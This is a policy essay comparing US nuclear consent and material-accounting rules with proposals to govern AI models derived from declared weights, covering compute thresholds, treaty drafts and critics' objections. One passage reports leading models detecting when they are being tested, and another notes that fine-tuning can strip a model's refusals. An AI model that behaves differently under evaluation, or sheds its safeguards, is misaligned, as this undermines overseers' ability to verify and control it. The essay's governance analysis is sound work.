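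In August 1978 the Department of Energy told the foreign relations committees of both houses of Congress that Japan wanted to send spent fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing. According to Kerr and Nikitin, this request was the first test of Section 131, and the United States approved it. Such an approval is legally called a "subsequent arrangement" because it follows an existing agreement and operates under it.

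A request like Japan's goes through these steps:

1. The Secretary of Energy consults the State and Defense Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. (In 1978 the list also included the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.)
2. If any of them thinks the arrangement might significantly contribute to proliferation, the State Department writes an unclassified assessment, normally within 60 days. The Secretary of Energy must wait for it.
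3. The Secretary of Energy publishes a finding in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that the arrangement "will not be inimical to the common defense and security". It cannot take effect for at least 15 days.
4. Because the request involves reprocessing, the Secretary also sends the two committees a report giving the reasons for approval. Congress must then have been in session for 15 days before the Secretary can go ahead, though the President can shorten the wait to 15 calendar days in an emergency.
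5. The Secretaries of Energy and State judge whether the reprocessing would significantly increase the risk of proliferation.

Congress does not have to vote for the arrangement. If it objects, it has to pass a law during the waiting period or afterwards.

The fourth and fifth steps also apply when a buyer wants to pass on more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium, which is one sixteenth of a significant quantity. For transfers of more than 2 kg, the Secretary of Energy must also consult the Secretary of Defense about protection against theft and terrorism.

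The judgment in the fifth step includes the "timely warning" test. The two Secretaries must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would learn of any diversion well before the state could turn the material into a nuclear explosive. For plants that processed spent reactor fuel before 10 March 1978, the Secretary of Energy need only "attempt to ensure" that conditions meet the standard.

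The timely warning test requires more than the IAEA's goal, which Greenberg describes as detecting a diversion within the time needed to convert the material. Converting separated plutonium oxide takes one to three weeks. If inspectors discover a diversion after two weeks, a state that needs three weeks has one left, and a faster state may have already finished. In the slower case, the IAEA could have met its goal, but the United States would have only a week to respond. Plutonium still in used fuel takes longer to convert, so approving reprocessing shortens the warning time that the test is supposed to protect.

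The law does not define how much warning is enough, and officials and critics have disagreed about whether the test is technical. Leonard Weiss, an aide to Senator John Glenn, one of the act's main sponsors, argued that it was "essentially" technical. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, considered a technical estimate of conversion time crucial but not the only factor. When the Reagan administration assessed Japan in 1987, it considered political and trade indicators as well as technical capabilities.

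Greenberg objects that the separate warning test would then be redundant, because the general judgment about proliferation risk already includes politics. This is a good objection to treating warning time as one factor among many. But "foremost" does not mean "only", so the text seems to leave some room for the view that a close ally poses little risk even if it could convert plutonium quickly.

### Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates

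The United States has used its veto very differently from one partner to another. For ten years it approved Japanese requests as they arose, and then the agreement that took effect in 1988 gave Japan consent in advance.

The main text of that agreement keeps the American rights over retransfer and reprocessing, but an implementing agreement gives American consent in advance for the life of the agreement, initially 30 years. Japan could send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing or reprocess it at home, including at plants not yet built. A separate subsequent arrangement in October 1988 gave 30-year consent to bring the plutonium back from Europe by sea. The United States can suspend its consent only "in the most extreme circumstances of exceptional concern" about proliferation or national security.

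India's agreement, in force since 2008, allows India to reprocess the fuel it covers only after building a new national reprocessing plant, which must operate under IAEA safeguards. A subsequent arrangement signed in July 2010 set the procedures for two such plants and allowed US officials to inspect their physical protection. Any further plant for fuel from American-supplied reactors would need another arrangement, submitted to Congress. The requirement for dedicated plants matters because India is outside the NPT and does not accept safeguards on its whole nuclear programme. According to the Arms Control Association, no US company has sold India a reactor since the deal, so the consent may have applied to little fuel.

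Under its 2009 agreement with the United States, the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory" or otherwise engage in enrichment or reprocessing there. The ban applies even to uranium and equipment with no American connection, so nobody has to trace their origin. If the UAE violates the ban, the United States can end cooperation and demand the return of its supplies and the special fissionable material produced with them. The UAE also had to bring an additional protocol into force before the United States would license exports.

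| Partner | In force since | Initial term and renewal | What the agreement settles in advance | What remains for later approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | July 1988 | 30 years, then until a party ends it | Reprocessing and related transfers within an agreed programme | Activities outside the programme |
| India | December 2008 | 40 years, then automatic 10-year renewals | Reprocessing in dedicated safeguarded plants | Procedures for any plant beyond the two covered in 2010 |
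| UAE | December 2009 | 30 years, no renewal terms | No enrichment or reprocessing in the country | A change would require revising the agreement |

American officials called the UAE terms the "gold standard", but the Atomic Energy Act does not require them. In December 2013 the Obama administration decided not to demand the same renunciation from every partner. Vietnam's 2014 agreement has only a statement in its preamble that the country intends to rely on the international fuel market.

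*Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026) counts both the UAE and Taiwan as partners that meet the gold standard, whereas Kerr and Nikitin treat the UAE's provisions as unique.

### Whether thirty years' advance consent gives the right away

The United States deliberately changed its policy to allow advance consent. The Carter administration reviewed requests one at a time, but in July 1981 President Reagan announced that the United States would not hold back civil reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programmes where he saw no proliferation risk. A year later the State Department offered approvals that would last for the life of defined programmes.

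Sweden and Norway were the first to receive these consents, in 1984. Their consent covered reprocessing at two named sites, La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain, but not the return of the separated plutonium. Japan's consent went further, and the 1996 agreement with the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), the EU's nuclear body, went further still. Greenberg says that the Euratom agreement contains no consent right over reprocessing. Its Article 8 authorises reprocessing at any facility Euratom designates.

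His legal argument starts from the words "without the prior approval of the United States". If an agreement can itself approve all future reprocessing, he argues, it does the same thing as one with no approval clause, so the requirement has no effect. Section 131 also requires comparing the risk of proliferation with the risk "at the time that approval is requested". An official can make that comparison for a shipment leaving this year, but not for a plant that will open in 20 years. The General Accounting Office similarly concluded in 1988 that nobody could be confident of timely warning throughout a 30-year period.

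The executive branch presented the new arrangements as a way of "implementing" its consent rights. The quoted words arguably allow this reading, since approval given decades ahead is still prior approval and they set no maximum interval. There is also a practical case for long-term approval, because a reprocessing plant takes years to build and decades to pay off, and a utility might reasonably refuse to invest if the US government could reject each batch of fuel.

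Congress has had chances to stop the practice. In March 1988 the Senate voted 53 to 30 against a resolution to block the Japanese agreement, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Department had opposed the agreement. A federal court had earlier dismissed a challenge to the Swedish and Norwegian agreements as a political question, without deciding whether they were lawful.

Greenberg accepts that these precedents and the courts' habit of deferring to agencies protect the policy. That deference now offers less protection than when he wrote, because in 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the decision he cites for it. The political-question ruling and decades of congressional acquiescence remain, so a successful lawsuit still looks unlikely.

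Greenberg's account of what Congress expected in 1978 is convincing. Lawmakers were reacting to careless approval of individual requests, and they probably would not have created such an elaborate review only to let one decision replace it for 30 years. But a later Congress accepted the change, and how much control the United States loses varies between agreements. The Swedish and Norwegian consents named the plants and let the United States withdraw consent in exceptional circumstances. The Japanese agreement also has a suspension clause, but its wording makes it very hard to use.

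When the United States consents to reprocessing or retransfer in advance, it mainly gives up the chance to reconsider when circumstances change. A supplier of AI weights that approved all future fine-tuning in advance would have the same problem, since it would be approving models that did not exist yet.

### Keeping accounts when suppliers' atoms mix

A consent right is useful only if both sides know which material it covers. Uranium from an Australian mine may mix with other uranium as it passes through a French conversion plant, an American enrichment plant and a Japanese reactor. Suppliers therefore rely on accounts that record an amount of material as "obligated", meaning that it carries conditions owed to a particular state.

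Australia's safeguards office, which tracks the country's uranium exports, applies two principles. Under equivalence, when Australian uranium is mixed with other uranium, the Australian obligation applies to an equal quantity of the same quality, so an operator cannot move it from enriched uranium to the same weight of natural or depleted uranium. Under proportionality, if a share of the material entering a process is Australian-obligated, the same share of the output is too. Euratom and the United States also record foreign obligations in their nuclear material accounts.

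Suppose a conversion plant holds 100 tonnes of natural uranium, of which 40 tonnes carry an Australian obligation, and a customer collects 10 tonnes. No measurement can show how much of that shipment was mined in Australia, but the accounting does not depend on it. If the accounts list the 10 tonnes as Australian-obligated, the plant has 30 obligated tonnes left. If they list the shipment as free of the obligation, all 40 stay at the plant. In both cases, the plant and the customer together hold 40 obligated tonnes.

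Suppose a reactor takes in 30 tonnes of fuel, all of the same enrichment, and 6 tonnes of it are Australian-obligated. The used fuel contains 250 kg of plutonium. One fifth of the fuel was Australian-obligated, so 50 kg of the plutonium is too. If 12 tonnes had been Australian-obligated, the figure would be 100 kg. This proportional rule has no threshold like the 0.3 in the IAEA's item-specific rules, above which the whole output is covered.

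The same material can also carry obligations to more than one supplier. If the United States supplied the reactor under a Section 123 agreement, all 250 kg of the plutonium carries an American obligation, and 50 kg of it also carries an Australian one. Reprocessing all the fuel would then need American approval for the whole amount and Australian approval for a fifth of it. If Australia refused, the operator could still ask to reprocess the other four fifths. A model merged from weights supplied by two states could likewise need two consents, but its developer could not separate out one state's share and hold it back.

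Companies can exchange obligations without moving material. Suppose one utility has 10 tonnes of Australian-obligated natural uranium at a plant in France, and another has 10 tonnes in Canada of equal quality but without that obligation. If the responsible authorities allow it, the utilities can transfer the Australian obligation in the accounts to the uranium in Canada, which frees the uranium in France from it. This can save the cost of shipping uranium across the Atlantic, and Australia's conditions still cover 10 tonnes in a country where Australia allows its uranium to be held.

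The exchange preserves the amount and quality of obligated material but breaks its link to particular atoms. Australia can therefore say that its conditions still cover the right quantity, but not where every atom from its mines has gone.

### Agreements in December 2026

In September 2026 Menton counted 26 Section 123 agreements in force. The 30-year term of the agreement with Euratom ended on 12 April 2026, but the agreement renews automatically for five years at a time, and Kerr and Nikitin still listed it as active that September. The first renewal would run until April 2031. Automatic renewal needs no new negotiation or congressional review, so the standing authorisation for reprocessing presumably continues.

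South Korea wants more freedom than its current agreement with the United States allows. The agreement took effect in November 2015 and runs until November 2035. It lets a high-level commission of the two governments approve South Korean uranium enrichment below 20 percent, but the United States opposed using this option until November 2025, when President Trump dropped the opposition. The Arms Control Association says the resulting talks do not include any transfer of American enrichment technology.

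South Korea still needs US consent to enrich or reprocess material covered by its nuclear agreement with the United States, and it is seeking to revise that agreement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. A US official quoted in the article saw opportunities for cooperation on enrichment and reprocessing but said many issues remained. According to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026), a South Korean presidential official said in late October that follow-up security negotiations were on hold, and the two sides had not scheduled a second round.

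Saudi Arabia's 30-year agreement with the United States was not yet in force in early December. The two energy ministers signed it in July, and the administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, quotes text saying that covered uranium "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after a two-year joint study. If the United States transfers the technology for a plant, enrichment there could go up to 5 percent, or up to 20 percent after another study.

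The United States would therefore keep its veto over enrichment of covered uranium. Menton points out that the agreement is unusual in describing a possible route to approval for a country with no operating reactor. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has said there is no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia in the near term.

The inspection terms of the U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal may matter more. The deal does not require an additional protocol. A separate bilateral agreement gives the IAEA extra access, but only at sites where the two countries cooperate. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), this would leave other future Saudi nuclear facilities outside the extra verification. The consent right also would not cover Saudi uranium enriched in a plant built without American supplies. Two confidential side letters may contain further restrictions.

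Congress has 90 days to review an agreement of this kind, not counting longer recesses. The agreement can then take effect unless a resolution of disapproval has become law, which in practice means Congress must override a presidential veto. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced such a resolution in October. ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026), published on 4 December, predicted a close Senate vote within days and said the deal could take effect after 14 December. The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, although Trump has said the deal depends on it.

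In July, the Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) cited the Saudi terms to argue for wider South Korean rights. The UAE could seek to revise its own agreement, which permits revision if the United States gives a neighbour more permissive terms.

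## The case for making obligations follow a model's descendants

A rule triggered only by training compute would miss the army's copy in the opening example, because the further training takes only about 6 × 10^21 operations. A count of supplied uranium would similarly miss the plutonium made from it. Nearly everything the copy can do comes from the original training run. If states agreed to declare the original model because of its capabilities, they have the same reason to declare a copy that shares them.

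Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the usual defence of compute thresholds. Regulators would rather act on what a model can do, but they often learn this only after it has been trained or even released, whereas they can know its training compute in advance. A high threshold also spares small developers, since only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and each carries out one or two a year.

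These are good reasons for using compute to decide which new models to examine. They are much weaker when the model is a copy of one that inspectors have already tested, because the inspectors know roughly what the copy can do before anyone trains it further.

To catch the army's copy by lowering the threshold, regulators would have to lower it by a factor of about 17,000, which would also catch a great many unrelated small models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, observe that models trained with around 10^22 operations have so far appeared innocuous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. That many operations produce a weak model when training starts from random weights. When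 training starts from a copy of a leading model, they produce one about as capable as the leading model and better at whatever job the trainer chose. Regulators can therefore tell these two cases apart by descent but not by compute.

A compute-only rule also gives states a reason to declare a general-purpose model, let inspectors test it, and only then do the training that would have worried them. Further training can also remove restraints, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests, so a clean test of the parent is weak evidence of how the modified copy will behave.

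Scher and colleagues warn that an innovation making much better use of fine-tuning would put their proposed agreement at serious risk, perhaps with little notice. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years. A rule on descent would cover a fine-tuned copy however efficient the fine-tuning was, but it would not cover a new model that a state trained from scratch, because that model would not descend from any declared one. The rule would therefore have to supplement a compute threshold rather than replace it.

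### Obligations that follow know-how

Plutonium is a physical substance and a model is information, so the rules on produced material are a limited precedent for AI. The ninth condition in Section 123a is a closer one because it concerns know-how. It extends the other eight conditions to whatever a buyer makes with American "sensitive nuclear technology".

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 defines sensitive nuclear technology as non-public information important for designing, building, operating or maintaining a plant for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production. Kerr and Nikitin list a test for export licences that covers nuclear material and equipment the recipient makes "by or through the use of" the exported technology.

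Suppose an American company gives a buyer the confidential design of a reprocessing plant. The buyer builds the plant with its own steel and workers, and uses it to process fuel made from domestic uranium and burned in a domestic reactor. Nothing physical in the plant or the plutonium came from the United States. If the buyer had also designed the plant, the United States would have no say over the plutonium. Because the design was American, the buyer may not use the plutonium for military purposes and needs American consent to send it abroad, and the United States can demand the plutonium if the buyer explodes a nuclear device.

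A supplied design resembles model weights in ways that supplied uranium does not. The United States still has the design after sharing it, and the buyer can use it repeatedly without using it up. The rule also covers something like distillation, since the plant contains no American parts, just as a student model need not contain any of its teacher's parameters. States have therefore already accepted obligations that extend from information to things made with it.

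But they have accepted less than a rule on AI derivatives would need. The American condition applies in the end to a plant or a stock of plutonium, which inspectors can visit, whereas a derivative model is just more information. The definition also excludes anything public, so the same reasoning would not cover weights that anyone can download.

### Plants built with transferred technology

Other suppliers have similar rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included 46 supplier governments in 2011, coordinates their export policies. Each government applies the group's guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own laws. The version in the group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011) deals with technology in several places.

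A supplier of enrichment technology should seek a binding promise that no plant "based on such technology" will produce uranium enriched above 20 percent. The promise covers the supplied plant and any later plant the buyer builds from what it learned. For enrichment methods already working on a significant scale by the end of 2008, suppliers should also avoid, as far as practicable, handing over the enabling design and manufacturing know-how, and should seek terms that prevent the buyer from replicating the plant. In effect, the buyer can use the equipment but cannot see how it works inside. The nearest AI equivalent is a company that lets customers use a model over the internet but keeps the weights.

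That second measure suggests that suppliers trust withholding know-how more than tracking it once they have shared it. The promise about later plants still serves a purpose, because a buyer learns something from any plant it runs.

The guidelines also cover what happens if a buyer's comprehensive safeguards agreement ends. Before exporting, a supplier should get the buyer's assurance that it would then accept new IAEA safeguards on everything transferred and on anything processed, produced or used in connection with the transfer. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the two states should arrange their own verification. If the buyer rejects the supplier's verification measures, it should let the supplier take back both the transferred items and the "derived" ones.

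The group's original guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978, went further on copied plants. They asked suppliers of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water technology to get the buyer's agreement to safeguards on any plant of the same type that it built during an agreed period. A plant counted as the same type if it used the same or a similar physical or chemical process. A state that had bought one centrifuge plant therefore could not avoid inspection of another built in that period by claiming the design was its own.

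The 2011 provisions on safeguards and sensitive exports contain no such presumption, probably because of a policy dating from April 1992. Under that policy, suppliers normally export to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers an enrichment plant whether or not the plant is a copy.

### Establishing derivation without tracing atoms

These rules rely on facts such as where the material has been or what the buyer received. Such facts are easier to establish than whether the product contains American or German atoms, which none of the rules requires anyone to show.

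The Zangger Committee, an informal group of nuclear exporters, ties safeguards to the facility where nuclear material is made or used. Its members began meeting in 1971 to agree on what the NPT required of exporters, and drew up a list of equipment whose export triggers safeguards. According to the committee's working paper for the treaty's 2000 review conference, a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty that buys a listed item must accept safeguards on nuclear material "produced, processed, or used in the facility" for which it wants the item (Zangger Committee, 2000). The list includes the primary coolant pumps of reactors. If such a state imports one pump for a reactor it built itself, it must put that reactor's plutonium under safeguards, even though the pump supplied neither the plutonium's atoms nor the neutrons that produced it.

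The American rule on sensitive technology relies on a record of the transfer. The government knows which design it licensed, so it can ask whether a particular plant uses it. The 1978 presumption depended only on the new plant's date and type, so nobody had to show where the buyer's engineers got their ideas.

An AI agreement could use all of these methods:

- It could cover every model trained in a facility while the declared weights were stored there.
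- It could require developers to record which models they started from and which models wrote their training data.
- It could presume that a developer with access to declared weights used them, if it produced a model of similar design and ability within, say, two years.

Tests on the finished models could support these rules, but the rules would not depend entirely on them. However, the rules would also cover some models that were not derived from the declared one in any way. The nuclear presumption was tolerable because a country builds few enrichment plants and takes years to build each one. AI developers produce models far more often, so the same presumption would be wrong more often, and developers would need a way to rebut it.

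### What published AI proposals include

Scher and colleagues have drafted the most detailed treaty text with terms on existing models, as an example for governments to adapt. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, monitor AI chips and restrict some research. The draft distinguishes a model's original training from any later training, which it calls post-training and caps at a lower level. It counts all training of models that existed before the agreement as post-training.

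| Operations in the run | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No oversight | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Report and approval | Report and approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Report and approval | Prohibited |
| Over 10^24 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A model's history matters only in the third row. Scher and colleagues justify the lower limit by noting that, in 2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations. Because many of those models had public weights, Scher and colleagues considered it infeasible to stop people from using them but feasible to stop large modifications.

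In the middle rows, the draft goes beyond what the IAEA can demand. The state must report a training run before it starts and supply the code, the data and an estimate of the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The coalition's technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after training, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

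The army's copy, however, would fall in the first row, where the draft requires no report or approval. The largest cluster that could stay unmonitored is equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the paper's estimate, such a cluster would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so the army's run would take four or five days. (A model with 10^12 parameters might not fit in those chips' memory. The army would then need a larger, monitored cluster, but a run of that size would still not need approval.)

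The draft also applies its limits to each run separately and has no rule for adding successive runs together. Twelve runs of 9 × 10^21 operations on the same weights would total 1.08 × 10^23, which is over the post-training limit, but none of them would need a report. Inspectors might treat them as one run that the state had split up, but the article on training doesn't require them to.

Its definition of a training run covers any process that optimises a model's parameters by a search or learning method. This includes fine-tuning but seems to exclude simple merging and compression, because averaging two sets of weights or storing weights in fewer bits involves no search or learning.

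The draft has no separate term for distillation. A student model that a developer trains from scratch on an old model's answers would presumably count as new, so its limit would be 10^24 operations, ten times the limit for fine-tuning the old model directly. This would give a developer who wants to build on an old model a reason to distil it rather than fine-tune it. The technical body could close this gap by leaving distillation off its list of approved techniques, which are the only ones allowed in runs above 10^22 operations.

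The draft has no end date, but a state may withdraw on 12 months' notice. During that time it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. The withdrawal terms do not mention model weights, although a general reference to assets that could enable superintelligence might cover them. The draft has no clear counterpart to a supplier's right to recover produced plutonium.

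Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and a treaty under which only states with approved regulation could import advanced chips. These plans would use suppliers' power much as nuclear exporters do, but they would control chips and use compute to decide which models get extra scrutiny. Belfield concedes that the plans would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

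*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and finds that those on non-proliferation tend to treat chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium. Some also propose securing model weights, but protecting weights from theft is a different aim from tracking what their lawful owner makes with them.

Neither Scher and colleagues nor Belfield proposes the full nuclear rule, in which coverage passes from each model to the models derived from it and the supplier has consent rights over later acts. The literature is large, so someone else may have proposed it. But the treaty draft that pays most attention to existing models uses their history only to set a lower limit on compute.

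### An illustrative clause

The clause below illustrates what the full transfer might look like. It does not come from any treaty or published draft. "The agency" is an imagined inspectorate, and "the annex" is a list that the parties would have to negotiate.

> This clause covers declared weights and every model that anyone makes from a covered model or by using one, whether by fine-tuning, merging, compression, distillation or another method. Each party shall report every covered derivative made in its jurisdiction to the agency within 30 days of completion, naming the models it came from, the method, and everyone who holds a copy. No party shall transfer a covered model abroad, or allow a modification listed in the annex, without prior written consent from the state that supplied the weights or, if no other state supplied them, from the agency's governing board. A party's duties for a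 covered model end only when the agency determines that the party has destroyed every copy, that the model no longer has any ability listed in the annex, or that equally capable models are public through no breach of this clause. These duties continue even if the agreement expires or the party withdraws from it.

| Part of the clause | Nuclear source | What changes for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Material produced "in or by the use of" safeguarded material, in the IAEA's item-specific rules, and the American condition on sensitive nuclear technology | The product is another piece of information |
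| Reporting | The inventory of supplied and produced material in an item-specific agreement | The report gives a model's parents instead of a weight in kilograms |
| Consent | American approval of retransfer and reprocessing under Section 123a | A board decides where there is no supplier |
| Grounds for ending | Material that is consumed, irrecoverable or too dilute to matter, and the exclusion of public information from sensitive nuclear technology | Return, export and substitution do not end the duties |
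| Survival after expiry | The IAEA Board's 1973 policy on produced material, and the safeguards condition in Section 123a | The duties also survive withdrawal |

The first paragraph makes coverage recursive, as in the IAEA rules. If the army fine-tunes its declared model and then distils the result into a small model for a drone, the clause covers both, whatever the size of the training runs. If the army later destroys every copy of the fine-tuned model, its duties for that model end, but the drone's model remains covered.

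The clause leaves out return and substitution because a state that sends weights back may keep a copy. It also has no minimum share or exemption for trivial use, and a working agreement would need one or the other. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, had 8 million users in April 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. If a declared model's weights were on such a site, the clause's second paragraph would oblige governments to report derivatives made by hobbyists they didn't know about. The clause as written suits weights that a government or a few companies hold.

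The list of changes that require consent should be short for a different reason. Developers fine-tune and compress models all the time, and a board that had to approve every change would probably grant requests automatically, as American officials did with reprocessing before 1978. The annex should name only changes that, like reprocessing, bring the product much closer to a forbidden use, such as training on weapons designs.

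Giving the decision to a board also departs from nuclear practice, since the IAEA has no general power to refuse reprocessing. The alternative, a veto only for states that supply weights, would favour the few countries that train leading models. Hatz describes a warning that Boudreaux and colleagues draw from the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to see any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead the same way.

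## The case against treating model weights like nuclear material

The illustrative clause takes its structure from rules about plutonium, which inspectors can enforce largely because they can weigh the material. They cannot check a file that way. The critics' case is easiest to understand from this difference, although most critics object to the nuclear comparison as a whole rather than to duties on derivatives.

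### Why inspectors can count plutonium

IAEA safeguards centre on accounting for material, as Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, explains. Inspectors divide a nuclear programme into areas and do the same sum for each one over a set period:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Matter does not vanish, so whatever enters an area must leave it, stay there or be accounted for in some other way. The amount unaccounted for should be zero, apart from measurement error. A reactor complicates the accounting because it burns uranium-235 and makes plutonium, but the operator can calculate both amounts from the fuel and the energy produced, and record them as a loss and a gain.

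The sum does not work for a file:

| | Plutonium store | Model copied secretly | Model sent to an ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 kg | 1 file | 1 file |
| Receipts | 120 kg | 0 | 0 |
| Shipments | 100 kg | 0 | 1 file |
| Closing stock | 512 kg | 1 file | 1 file |
| Missing | 8 kg | 0 | −1 file |

The plutonium store is short by 8 kg, a full significant quantity, and its operator has to explain the loss. When an officer secretly copies a model onto a portable drive, the balance is zero, just as it would be if nobody had touched the file. A model with 10^12 parameters stored in 16 bits each takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. When the state openly sends a copy abroad, the balance is minus one. In a plutonium store, that would mean material had appeared from nowhere, but it is the normal result of sending someone a file.

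Nuclear accounting is weaker in practice than this sum suggests. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could go missing within the measurement error. The IAEA therefore also uses seals, cameras and short-notice inspections. An AI inspectorate could apply the same measures to a computer that holds declared weights, and keep the computer off any network.

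Seals would still be less useful for model weights than for nuclear material. An inspector who finds a broken seal on a plutonium store can weigh what is left and work out how much is missing. Copying weights leaves the original file in place, so an inspector who finds a broken seal on a server can't tell from the file whether anyone copied it, or how many times.

Gomes proposes making copies countable by running the most capable models only on hardware that proves its identity and tying each authorised copy to particular machines. Researchers have built prototypes of the technology that prevents copying, but mainly for ordinary processors. In tests that Gomes cites, graphics chips ran models about 12 times as fast as those processors on average, so for now the method suits small models. The proposal also would not control weights that had already leaked and could run on older chips.

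### What tests cannot prove

IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being better physicists than the people they inspect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that AI capabilities have no comparable physical markers. A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and the paper cites work in which leading models detected tests with up to 80 percent accuracy.

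This is an objection to judging models by their abilities. A rule based on descent partly avoids the objection, because it would cover the army's copy whatever the tests showed. But the illustrative clause lets duties end once the agency determines that a model no longer has any listed ability. If Rost is right, the agency could never be sure of that, so it would have to accept a fallible finding or drop this ground for ending the duties.

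### No equivalent of 8 kilograms

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes a broader argument against the comparison. The think tank CSET credits the article to Lauren Kahn of CSET and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations. They argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, because even a crude bomb immediately changes a country's position. The value of AI increases gradually with performance, so there is no obvious point at which having it becomes dangerous.

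An AI agency could still choose a threshold, since the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium is itself only a planning figure. But 8 kg of plutonium will be as dangerous in 20 years as it is now, whereas a threshold for AI goes out of date quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest training run would be a quarter of the size of the largest run a year later, and a sixteenth after two years. It would soon cover more than the leading systems, while better methods would let some developers match the abilities of the original leaders with too little computation to reach it.

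Quantity also matters less for models than for nuclear material. Sixteen kilograms of plutonium can make about twice as many bombs as eight, but a second copy of a model adds little unless its owner has more chips to run it on.

### Weights that anyone can download

A supplier can demand plutonium back, but nobody can recall weights from everyone who has downloaded them. Gomes compares published weights to strong encryption. The United States tried to restrict its export in the 1990s but failed because people could copy the code.

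Exempting public models, as the American rules on sensitive nuclear technology exempt public information, would make duties based on descent workable but would also create a way around them. Kahn and Horowitz suggest that open models a little behind the leaders may be good enough for most core military functions, including intelligence. They use this to argue that states would have less reason to stockpile controlled chips, but it applies equally to duties based on descent. An army that wants to sort intercepted messages could avoid those duties by starting from a public model.

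An army could use a public model to avoid a developer's conditions, just as a reactor operator can use domestic uranium to avoid a supplier's. A rule on derived models would then matter only for abilities that unpublished models have and public ones lack. Those may include the most dangerous abilities, so the rule could still be worth having, but it would cover much less than the nuclear rules do.

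### A technology with mostly civilian uses

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) had already objected that the two technologies are very different. Kahn and Horowitz say one of the main differences is that AI is more general. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every sector, and even militaries mostly want it for purposes other than weapons.

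A veto over fine-tuning could affect more people than a veto over reprocessing does, since it could extend to hospitals, banks and schools rather than a few utilities. The civilian use of models does not defeat the comparison on its own, because civilian nuclear fuel can also have military uses, which is why the IAEA inspects it.

Requiring supplier consent would also burden some countries more than others. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those countries have regions with the graphics chips that AI needs. Countries without such hardware depend heavily on adapting models trained elsewhere, so the requirement would give foreign governments a say over these countries' main way of getting AI. Requiring consent only for a short list of dangerous changes would reduce this problem but not remove it, because suppliers would still have the most influence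 over the list.

Hatz replies to such critics that a comparison can be useful even if the two cases are not closely similar. Nuclear history supplies concepts and warnings, and we also learn something by finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good defence of studying the precedent, but it gives less support to copying a particular rule, which Hatz accepts would require closer similarity.

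### Hundreds of thousands of derivatives

A country has few reprocessing plants, but almost anyone can fine-tune an open model. Hugging Face (2026) says its site grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025.

The Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how many derivatives inspectors might have to check. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on the site, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day during the first seven months of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000 that August. Alibaba may have included other websites or used a looser definition. If each new derivative took an inspector one working day, Qwen alone would require about 200 inspectors on duty every day of the year.

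Counts of model derivatives depend heavily on which ones are included. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) includes only those with more than five downloads whose parent is on its list of about 1,500 models, and it excludes files repackaged for use on personal computers. By that count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026.

Most recorded chains of derived models are short. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models and found 191,072 links between a parent and a child, 40,922 chains of two links and 10,965 chains of three, although some chains ran to nearly 40 generations. These figures include only links that developers chose to record.

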